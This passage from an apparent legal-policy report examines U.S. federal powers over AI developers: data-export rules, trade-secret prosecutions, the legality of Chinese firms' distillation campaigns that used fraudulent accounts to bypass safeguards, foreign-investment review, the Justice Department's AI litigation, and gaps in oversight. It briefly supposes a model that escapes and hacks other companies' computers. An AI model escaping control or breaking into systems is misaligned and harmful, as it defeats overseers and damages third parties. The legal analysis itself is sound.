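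If the vendor is in Shanghai, this is a restricted transaction. CISA's requirements would stop the vendor from seeing any data it could link to a person. Removing names might not be enough, because a user may have mentioned a hometown, an employer and a rare disease, which together could identify them. The developer would have to remove such details or find another vendor.

A Singapore company that is 60% Chinese-owned would face the same restrictions. If Chinese owners held only 30%, the company would not normally be a covered person, and the developer could hire it without meeting CISA's requirements. The developer still could not use that company to route the data to China, because the rules also ban evasion.

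The developer could not legally sell the conversations to a Chinese developer, even with good security. It could sell them to a company in India if the contract barred resale to covered persons, and it would have to report any breach of that term it learned about.

The rules can also apply to a finished model. In one of the department's examples, the American subsidiary of a company from one of the six countries trains a chatbot on bulk health data, knowing that users could prompt it to reproduce the data. Selling the parent company access to the chatbot would then be a banned transfer of data. A developer that sells a model to covered persons therefore has a legal reason to test whether users can prompt it to reproduce its training data.

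The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Much valuable training data, such as programming problems or essays by experts, is not about anyone's private life, so the Data Security Program would not normally apply to it.

### Trade secret theft and economic espionage

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights, training methods and chip designs can all qualify. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret carries up to 10 years in prison. If the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, the crime is economic espionage, and the maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

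Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In 2022 he began copying files about the chips and software in the data centers where Google trains AI models. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

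In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had told investors about China's national AI policies and applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government, but Chhabria did not think this was enough. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

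On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google about $190,000. News reports differ on the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. Ding is appealing.

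The sentence is light for someone who took thousands of pages of secrets from one of the world's leading AI companies, and it may do little to deter an engineer whom a rival offers millions of dollars. The government then turned to sanctions, which it could impose without convincing a jury. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. The sanctions followed investigations by the department and the FBI, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). They bar Americans from investing significant sums in the five.

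Cases against foreign companies can be harder still. In July 2026 the department dropped a 15-year-old case against Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. Prosecutors had accused the companies of stealing DuPont's method for making a white pigment.

### Whether distillation is a crime

A rival can learn from a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation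 a legitimate research technique but said these companies had broken the American developers' terms of use and bypassed their safeguards.

Breaking a company's terms of use is not in itself a federal crime, so prosecutors would need to show that distillation violated a federal law. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that trade secret law, the seemingly obvious choice, is a poor fit because a model gives its ordinary answers to anyone with an account. Distillation does not copy the model's weights, which are secret.

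Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* takes the opposite view, arguing that fake accounts and hidden identities are "improper means" of acquiring a secret. That may be right, but prosecutors would still have to identify the secret, and an answer that any customer could get does not become a secret just because someone used improper means to get it.

Their best candidate for a trade secret is probably the model's hidden reasoning. Many developers show users only a summary of the steps a model takes before it answers. In July Sokhansanj wrote that a trade secret claim would be different if distillers could get full private reasoning, but that there was no evidence this was happening. Two months later, the three agencies listed extracting models' reasoning among the companies' tactics, though the agencies may have meant only reasoning shown to users. If the companies obtained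 reasoning that developers had kept private, the case for theft is much stronger than it was in July.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may be a better fit. After *Van Buren*, a customer who uses a permitted account for a forbidden purpose probably does not violate the Act. Someone who returns under a false name after the developer has blocked them has a weaker defense, because they have evaded a restriction on access. Sokhansanj points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used others' credentials to take records from a public website. Anthropic has said that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Prosecutors would have to show that the companies used those accounts to evade a block, and did not merely break a contract.

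Prosecutors might also charge wire fraud if a distiller lies about its identity or location to get access that the developer would otherwise refuse. After *Kousisis*, they would not have to prove that the developer lost money. But they would have to prove that the distiller was trying to obtain property, and courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as property.

Even with a stronger legal theory, prosecutors could not imprison suspects who stayed in China. The Center for Data Innovation thinks large campaigns of fake accounts likely violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but notes that the United States often cannot enforce criminal charges against people in China. An indictment could still stop suspects from traveling and support sanctions. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would provide for sanctions.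 Another bill, with sponsors from both parties, would have NIST write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

Congress would have to draft any new crime carefully, because American companies distill models too. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had done some distillation of OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally distill one another's models. A ban aimed at Chinese companies could outlaw ordinary research in the United States and protect the largest developers from smaller American rivals.

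### Foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. The Treasury chairs it and writes its regulations, and the Attorney General is a member. The committee can review any deal that gives a foreign buyer control. It can also review smaller stakes in sensitive businesses, such as those with controlled technology or large amounts of personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, private technical information or a say in important decisions.

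The committee normally has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation. It can approve a deal on conditions, but only the president can block one. Lawyers in the department's National Security Division assess the risks and help negotiate and monitor the conditions. A company that breaks the conditions can face a civil penalty of $5 million, or more if the deal is large. If a company defies the president's order, the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it.

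In 2023, for example, the Biden administration reportedly made an investment fund backed by Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, sell its stake in Rain AI, a California start-up that designs AI chips.

An AI developer that needed approval for a foreign investment might have to accept conditions on where it stores its weights, who may see them and how it screens staff. The department's lawyers could then monitor its compliance for years. This is close to supervision, but the conditions must address a risk that arises from the foreign investment. The committee could require a developer to keep an investor away from a dangerous model, but could not use the investment to rewrite the developer's safety tests. Developers can often avoid review by selling foreign investors small stakes without special rights.

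### Emergency economic powers

The president has the broadest economic powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, and then block transactions in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. The Data Security Program depends on this law, as do most American sanctions, so a president could dismantle the program without asking Congress.

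The president usually tells the Treasury, Commerce or the Attorney General to write the detailed rules. The Justice Department prosecutes willful violations, which carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. It also defends the president's orders in court.

The government does not always win in court. In 2020 President Trump tried to use the law to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, but two federal judges blocked the ban, largely because Congress had exempted personal communications and "informational materials" such as films and photographs from these powers. A company that wanted to keep offering a Chinese chatbot could make a similar argument about the chatbot's text. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that the law does not allow the president to impose tariffs.

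Presidents can also use the law to restrict Americans' dealings abroad. A Treasury program that began in January 2025 bars Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI.

### A dangerous model with no foreign party

Suppose an American company trains a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company's owners, staff and customers are all American, it runs the model in Texas, and it has not misused personal data. It plans to sell the model to the American public next week.

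The department could do almost nothing about this under the laws in the table. The company is not exporting anything or sending data abroad. No foreign investor is involved, so the committee has no deal to review. The emergency powers law requires a danger that comes from abroad, and this one does not. Trade secret law would help the company by punishing an employee who stole the model.

Real developers have more foreign connections than this one, including investors, staff and customers from other countries. The government could use those connections to restrict who gets a model. If Commerce wrote a new control on weights, for example, a developer might need a license to run its model in a data center abroad, and Commerce could make the license depend on good security. But the developer could still sell the same model at home. It could also avoid the control by posting the weights online,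 unless Commerce also changed how its rules treat published technology.

Some presidential powers apply even when no foreign party is involved. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep industry ready for war, to require developers to report large training runs and safety test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later president could try to restore the requirement while the law remains in force, but reporting test results would not prevent a developer from selling its model. The government can also refuse to buy from a company it considers a security risk, though the company could still sell its model to everyone else. That power is at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

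## The department as the government's lawyer in AI disputes

When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it, Justice Department lawyers defended the Pentagon. Federal agencies generally cannot send their own lawyers to court, because the law reserves most of that work for the department. The department can also enter lawsuits between other parties when it thinks federal interests are at stake. It did so at least four times in 2026 in cases involving AI developers, and each time its arguments favored the developer.

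### How the department takes part

Much of this work is defending agency decisions or rules that someone has asked a court to overturn. The judge usually asks whether the agency had the legal power to act, followed the required procedure and gave a rational explanation. The agency does not have to show that it made the best choice.

The department can also intervene, which means joining an existing lawsuit as a party. It can then make its own claims, submit evidence and appeal. To intervene, it needs a statute that allows it or a judge who agrees that it has enough at stake.

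The department can file a statement of interest, a written account of the government's view, without becoming a party to the case. Under 28 U.S.C. 517, the Attorney General can send any of the department's lawyers to "attend to the interests of the United States" in a federal or state court. The judge does not have to follow the statement, and the department cannot appeal if the judge rejects it.

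| Dispute | The department's part | Whom it helped | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law | Moved to intervene | xAI | A judge paused enforcement, then the state repealed the law |
| xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on fake nude images | Statement of interest | xAI | An appeals court put the law on hold |
| The NAACP's pollution suit against xAI | Intervened and sought dismissal | xAI | The judge let the suit continue |
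| The New York Times' copyright suit | Statement of interest | OpenAI and Microsoft | Pending in November 2026 |
| Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon | Defended the Pentagon | The Pentagon | One measure unlawful, another upheld |

### The AI Litigation Task Force

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which required the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force. In a January 2026 memo published by the Department of Justice, Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that the task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy.

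The Attorney General or a designee was to chair the group, with the Associate Attorney General as vice chair. The memo also told members to consult four White House advisers about which laws to challenge. The group is now part of the SI Task Force.

Bondi listed two legal theories, preemption and interstate commerce, and added that the group could challenge laws that were "otherwise unlawful". That phrase could cover arguments about free speech or equal treatment.

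The interstate commerce theory rests on a limit that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over trade between states. A state usually cannot favor its own businesses over those from elsewhere. Most state AI laws treat local and outside developers alike, so the department would have to argue that they burden national trade too heavily. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers argued that a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens would change farming across the country, but the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their suit. A developer that had to change its national model to satisfy one state would face the same difficulty.

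Free speech is a stronger argument against laws that control what a model may say than against laws that require disclosure. A state would struggle to defend a rule about how chatbots discuss politics, but courts often let governments require companies to disclose plain facts, such as a security breach. Free speech rights belong to the companies, so the department would normally need a federal interest of its own to sue.

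### Why an executive order cannot preempt state law

Preemption is the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Congress can override state laws expressly. Courts can also find a state law preempted because a company cannot obey both it and federal law, because it obstructs Congress's aims, or because Congress has left no room for the states in that field. Every form of preemption depends on federal law, and Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety.

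An executive order cannot fill that gap because the Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas was not bound by a memorandum from President George W. Bush telling state courts to reconsider the cases of some Mexican prisoners in line with an international court's judgment. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court added that federal officials' enforcement priorities do not override state law either.

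A president's order or an agency's rule can preempt state law if Congress has given the president or the agency the necessary power. Executive Order 14365 therefore directed the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC to consider how their existing powers might displace state AI laws. It also called for a bill to send to Congress, which, if enacted, would be a much firmer basis for preemption.

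The order required the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws by 11 March 2026. Commerce had not released a list when the Justice Department entered its first case in April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that the president's order had opponents in both parties.

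### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to stop "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and university admissions. It covered AI developers and the businesses that used their systems. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law. The Justice Department moved to intervene on 24 April, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

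The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to its *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). It did not rely on either of the theories Bondi had named. It objected to the law's requirement that companies prevent disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral system has worse effects on one race or sex than another. It also objected to the law's exception for discrimination meant to increase diversity.

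The choice of legal theory may have been practical. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General intervene in important equal-protection cases about race or sex, but no similar statute covers suits about interstate commerce.

The diversity exception was easier to challenge because the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at two universities in 2023. The challenge to disparate impact was more ambitious because federal employment law also prohibits some practices that have unjustified unequal effects. A judge who fully accepted the department's argument would therefore cast doubt on part of federal civil rights law.

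No judge decided that question before the law changed. On 27 April Judge Cyrus Chung barred Colorado from enforcing the law before the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, or for any violation that occurred up to 14 days after that ruling, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026). Colorado then repealed the law, as Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The replacement drops mandatory bias audits and takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026).

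xAI and the department therefore got much of what they wanted without winning the case. Their pressure probably helped, but Colorado legislators had already postponed the law once because of objections from business.

### Minnesota's ban on fake nude images

Minnesota's law bars companies from letting users "nudify" people, which means creating realistic images of a real person's intimate body parts that the original photo did not show. Companies that violate it face a penalty of up to $500,000. State legislators passed the law 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI sued a few days before the law took effect on 1 August, arguing that it violated free speech.

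The department filed a statement of interest on 18 August. It said the Minnesota law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Constantin reported that the department took no side on whether the judge should block the law immediately.

Neither point is enough to establish preemption. States can usually be stricter than Congress unless a federal statute stops them, and a state law can be bad for an industry without being unconstitutional. xAI's own objections are more substantial. The company says it can be liable for an image that it neither knew about nor meant to allow. A court might find that such a rule makes companies block lawful images too.

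On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. He did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue.

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny noted. It is therefore unclear whether the department's arguments persuaded the judges.

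The filing is also in some tension with the president's order, which instructed officials drafting the bill for Congress not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. Minnesota says it passed the ban partly because products like xAI's Grok Imagine generate a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material. xAI says the tool has "rigorous protections" against making sexualized images of real people.

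### The pollution suit against xAI

The department went furthest in a case about a data center's power supply. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and a subsidiary over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power xAI's Colossus 2 data center across the state line in Memphis. The NAACP says the turbines lack the permits and pollution controls that federal and state law require, and it wants a court to stop the turbines until xAI complies.

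The Clean Air Act allows such "citizen suits" by private groups. The companies could owe up to $124,426 per day for each violation, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). A single violation lasting 100 days could therefore cost them about $12.4 million, payable to the Treasury. Mississippi's environmental agency had decided that the temporary turbines did not need permits, but the NAACP disputes this.

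On 15 June the department asked to intervene and have the case dismissed over the NAACP's objection. It argued that the power to enforce federal law belongs to the executive branch, which may decide not to act. It also said the suit threatened national security. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a supporting statement that Grok had helped American forces use over 2,000 munitions in 96 hours during a military operation.

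On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to dismiss it. Moltzen explains that Congress gave officials one way to block a citizen suit, which is to bring their own civil enforcement case and pursue it diligently. The Environmental Protection Agency had not brought a case against xAI. Brown considered the national security argument irrelevant to the request for dismissal.

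In the False Claims Act, Congress expressly allowed the government to dismiss a whistleblower's suit, after a hearing, even if the whistleblower objects. The department wanted the same power under the Clean Air Act, but that law contains no such provision.

The department tried again on 23 October, asking Brown to declare that the case cannot continue against the government's will. On 30 October the court also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, according to Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP. Neither ruling settled whether xAI broke the law.

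A win for the department could affect lawsuits well beyond AI. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* points out that nearly every major federal environmental statute allows citizen suits. If officials could end these suits at will, a company with friends in the administration could escape both public and private enforcement.

### The copyright filing

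The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train AI models without permission. A central question is whether the training was fair use, an exception to copyright. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original.

Courts have not settled how fair use applies to AI training. In June 2025 one federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Two days later another judge there ruled for Meta, but warned that training could often be unlawful if a model's output harmed the market for the originals.

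In March 2026 the administration said courts should decide whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. On 1 September the department filed a statement of interest siding with the AI companies. The filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, according to Fischer (2026), in *Scoop*. Senior officials signed it, but no career antitrust lawyers did.

The omission of the Copyright Office matters because the office had studied the question. In a draft report in May 2025, it concluded that some commercial training on copyrighted works would go beyond fair use. The department may disagree, but a statement of interest is supposed to represent the whole government. A judge might give this one less weight after learning that the government's copyright experts had no part in it.

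In November seven House Democrats, led by Chellie Pingree of Maine, were circulating a letter to Blanche about the filing. They asked for the drafts and the names of any outside companies or organizations that had contributed legal analysis or other material, with answers due by the end of the month. Fischer reports no evidence that a company influenced the department, which did not immediately respond to her request for comment.

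### The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then posted that he was directing the Pentagon to label the company a "supply-chain risk". Neither post cited any legal authority, according to Mortlock, Mosman and Levine's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026).

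The Pentagon then used two statutes that let it exclude risky suppliers. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that each has its own process for court review, so Anthropic sued in both the federal trial court for Northern California and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

In California the main claim was retaliation. The First Amendment prevents the government from punishing a contractor for speaking on public issues, although it can refuse a contract for other reasons. On 26 March the judge temporarily blocked one of the Pentagon's orders, saying that officials appeared to have punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety (CGTN, 2026). In August the judge ruled that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation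 was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

The department did better in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military technology during a conflict.

On 25 September the same court upheld that designation two to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Anthropic had argued that the decision was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's powers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough reason to think that further use of Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

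The two results are compatible because the courts reviewed different designations under different laws. The wording may have mattered, since the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", which is easier to apply to an American supplier.

The defeat in Washington is costly for Anthropic despite its victory in California. The Pentagon has ended its contracts with the company, begun removing Claude and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

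### Investigating companies while supporting them in court

The department often supports a company in one case and investigates it in another. Different divisions usually handle the two cases, and a civil lawyer may know nothing about a criminal inquiry. For AI, however, the SI Task Force does both jobs, and Woodward, one of its leaders, publicly defended the attempt to end the NAACP's suit, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). He would also help coordinate the response if agents suspected xAI of a crime.

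The department's civil filings could also weaken a later prosecution. Its lawyers have told a court that Grok's continued operation is "a matter of paramount national security". xAI could quote that line when asking prosecutors not to bring a charge that might disrupt the company. A developer accused of criminal copyright infringement, which must be willful, could cite the department's September filing as evidence that it honestly believed its training was lawful.

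The department says it is protecting national interests. Bondi's memo warned of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would be especially hard on start-ups. This concern has some merit, since a developer usually offers the same model nationwide and two states could make conflicting demands. But the administration has not shown that Colorado's or Minnesota's law conflicted with another state's, and Congress is better placed than a judge to choose a national rule.

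In Mississippi, the department argued that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security", according to the Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*. The military's use of Grok gives the government a real interest in the data center's power supply, but that does not explain why xAI should be exempt from permits that other power plants need.

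Critics say the department favors xAI. In *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI* (2026), the NAACP accused the department of arguing that the company could break the law "solely because the Trump administration says so". Three of the department's four filings in private suits helped xAI, and Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024.

The pattern suggests favoritism but does not prove it. The department had the chance to get involved in Colorado and Minnesota because xAI brought those cases itself. The copyright filing helped OpenAI, Musk's rival. The record fits a policy of supporting AI developers in general about as well as a policy of helping Musk.

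The claim that the government retaliated against Anthropic is stronger because a judge in California found retaliation after examining evidence, although the D.C. Circuit upheld a related measure. If the department later prosecuted Anthropic, the company's lawyers would surely cite that ruling and argue that the charges were political. That argument would probably fail. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court required defendants who claim selective prosecution to show that similar people were not charged and that prosecutors had an improper motive, so a Pentagon official's hostility would not be enough.

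Leniency toward a favored company would be even harder to challenge in court. Congress could still investigate it, and Democrats will have more power to demand the department's records when they take control in January 2027.

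## What federal law leaves without an overseer

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it could guide an untrained person through making a virus capable of killing thousands. The company does not release the model or tell anyone outside about it, but several hundred of its engineers use it every day on the company's own servers to speed up their research. In doing this, the company breaks no federal law.

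The department would probably never learn of the test results. No federal law requires the developer to report them, and prosecutors cannot demand a company's records just to find out whether a lawful model is safe. An engineer might call the FBI, but would have no clear federal protection against being fired for it. The Commerce Department's testers might find the danger themselves, but only if the company chose to give them the model.

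If an engineer did call the FBI, agents could interview anyone willing to talk, but they could not make the company run further tests, such as checking how easily a thief could copy the model.

Federal officials cannot delay the use of a new AI model. The law requires a waiting period before large mergers but has none for AI models, so a developer can start using a new model the day its training ends.

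To stop the model, the department would need a court order, and the judge would ask which law the company was breaking. An official would probably phone the chief executive first to ask for a pause. Many companies would agree, if only to stay on good terms with the government, but a company could legally refuse.

### Six missing functions

An agency that could deal with this company would need six things that the department lacks.

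| Function | Use in this case | Nearest federal power | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards before release or use | Say how much danger is too much | The department's December 2026 memo on compliance programs | Not binding, and sets no limit on what a model can do |
| Mandatory reporting | Make the company disclose its test results | The president's power to demand information under the Defense Production Act | Federal reporting duty for developers ended in January 2025 |
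| Inspection | Let officials examine the model and its security | Search warrant | Needs probable cause of a crime |
| Approval | Make the company wait for permission | Merger review and foreign investment review | Cover deals, not models |
| Emergency stop | Halt the model's use at once | Injunction | Needs a legal basis, usually a violation of a statute |
| Technical expertise | Judge whether the test results are right | Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models only if the developer agrees |

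Some of these functions depend on others. Officials cannot stop a model they do not know about, and a report of test results is of little use if nobody in government can tell whether the tests were sound. But Congress would not have to supply all six functions at once. For example, it could require developers to report dangerous test results without requiring anyone to approve their models.

### Injunctions against a model

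The Justice Department would have more trouble finding a law that entitles it to an emergency stop than getting a court to act quickly. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side.

The federal statute on biological weapons comes closest to filling this gap. It lets the department ask a court to stop someone from developing or possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system that has no apparent peaceful purpose, or from preparing to make a weapon. But an AI model is not an agent, toxin or delivery system, and its developer is not preparing to make a weapon. Teaching someone to make a biological weapon is a separate crime, but only if the teacher intends the knowledge to be used in a violent crime or knows that the student plans such a crime.

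Nuclear weapons are an exception because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about how to design them, even if a private person works it out without government help. The Attorney General can seek an injunction against someone who is about to disclose it unlawfully. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The department dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. A developer about to release a model that explains bomb designs might face the same kind of suit. Congress has passed no comparable law for biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in published research.

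Courts have shut down dangerous software when the department had a statute to rely on. Coreflood was a program that criminals planted on hundreds of thousands of computers to steal passwords and banking details. In 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut let the government replace the criminals' control servers and send infected computers a command to stop running the program. The department relied on laws that allow injunctions against wire fraud and illegal wiretapping. A judge could also order a developer to switch off a model, but the developer in this case is not defrauding or wiretapping anyone, so those laws would not apply.

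The department might lack a basis for an injunction even if a model escaped and began breaking into other companies' computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims seek one but does not give the department a similar right. The developer would probably also lack the criminal intent that the main hacking offenses require.

### Suing over a public nuisance

Without a suitable statute, the department could fall back on a claim of public nuisance. A public nuisance is an interference with a right that everyone shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river, and governments have long been able to sue to end one.

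The leading federal case is *In re Debs* (1895). In 1894 Eugene Debs's railroad union refused to handle trains with cars made by the Pullman company, whose workers were on strike, and traffic through Chicago largely stopped. The government obtained an injunction, and Debs went to jail for contempt after ignoring it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld his sentence, holding that the government could ask its own courts to remove an obstruction to interstate commerce and the mail without relying on a statute that authorized the suit.

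The Supreme Court has never overruled *Debs*, but judges have since read it narrowly. In *United States v. Mattson* (1979), the Ninth Circuit refused to let the department sue over conditions at a Montana institution for people with intellectual disabilities, because no statute authorized the suit. Congress authorized such suits by statute the following year.

The department tried again in 2021, when it sued Texas over a law that let private citizens enforce a ban on most abortions. A trial judge relied partly on *Debs* in granting an injunction, but an appeals court suspended it within days. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case without deciding whether the department could sue.

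Courts also tend to stay out of matters that Congress has assigned to someone else. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a federal nuisance claim over power plants' carbon emissions because Congress had given the job of regulating those emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. No agency has the job of supervising AI models, so an AI developer could not make quite the same argument. But it could point out that Congress specified when the department can seek an injunction over biological weapons and did not mention software.

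If the department tried to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, the developer would also invoke free speech. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. Several justices stressed that Congress had not authorized such an order. A company that uses its model only internally would have a weaker free speech argument.

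A judge might well accept a claim based on *Debs* if a model were shutting down hospitals in several states. But in the hypothetical case nobody has been hurt, and the judge would probably refuse. The department would be asking the judge to stop a lawful activity because of the company's own test results, and no statute sets an acceptable level of risk.

### The reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

For about a year, the federal government required developers to report dangerous test results. In October 2023, President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, which directed the Commerce Department to collect the results under the Defense Production Act. That law lets the president demand information from companies about the country's industrial capacity for defense. Willfully refusing can lead to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine.

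The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take roughly 290 days to reach that total. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations.

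A developer had to describe its current and planned training runs, how it protected the model's weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. Until the government issued its own guidance on testing, the order specifically required developers to report any results on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. These requirements applied whether or not the company meant to release the model. The developer in the hypothetical case would therefore have had to report to Commerce if its model was large enough, but Commerce could not have ordered it to stop using the model.

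Commerce sent developers its first questions in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Critics argued that a law about wartime production did not authorize peacetime oversight of AI, but no court ruled on the question. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, as CGTN noted, and the proposed rule never took effect.

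The reporting duty was too short-lived to show whether such reports make models safer. Its history shows that a president can impose such a duty without a new statute and that the next president can remove it just as easily. Much of the Defense Production Act, including the power to demand information, also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

### The Accord

The administration relies mainly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord, a pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

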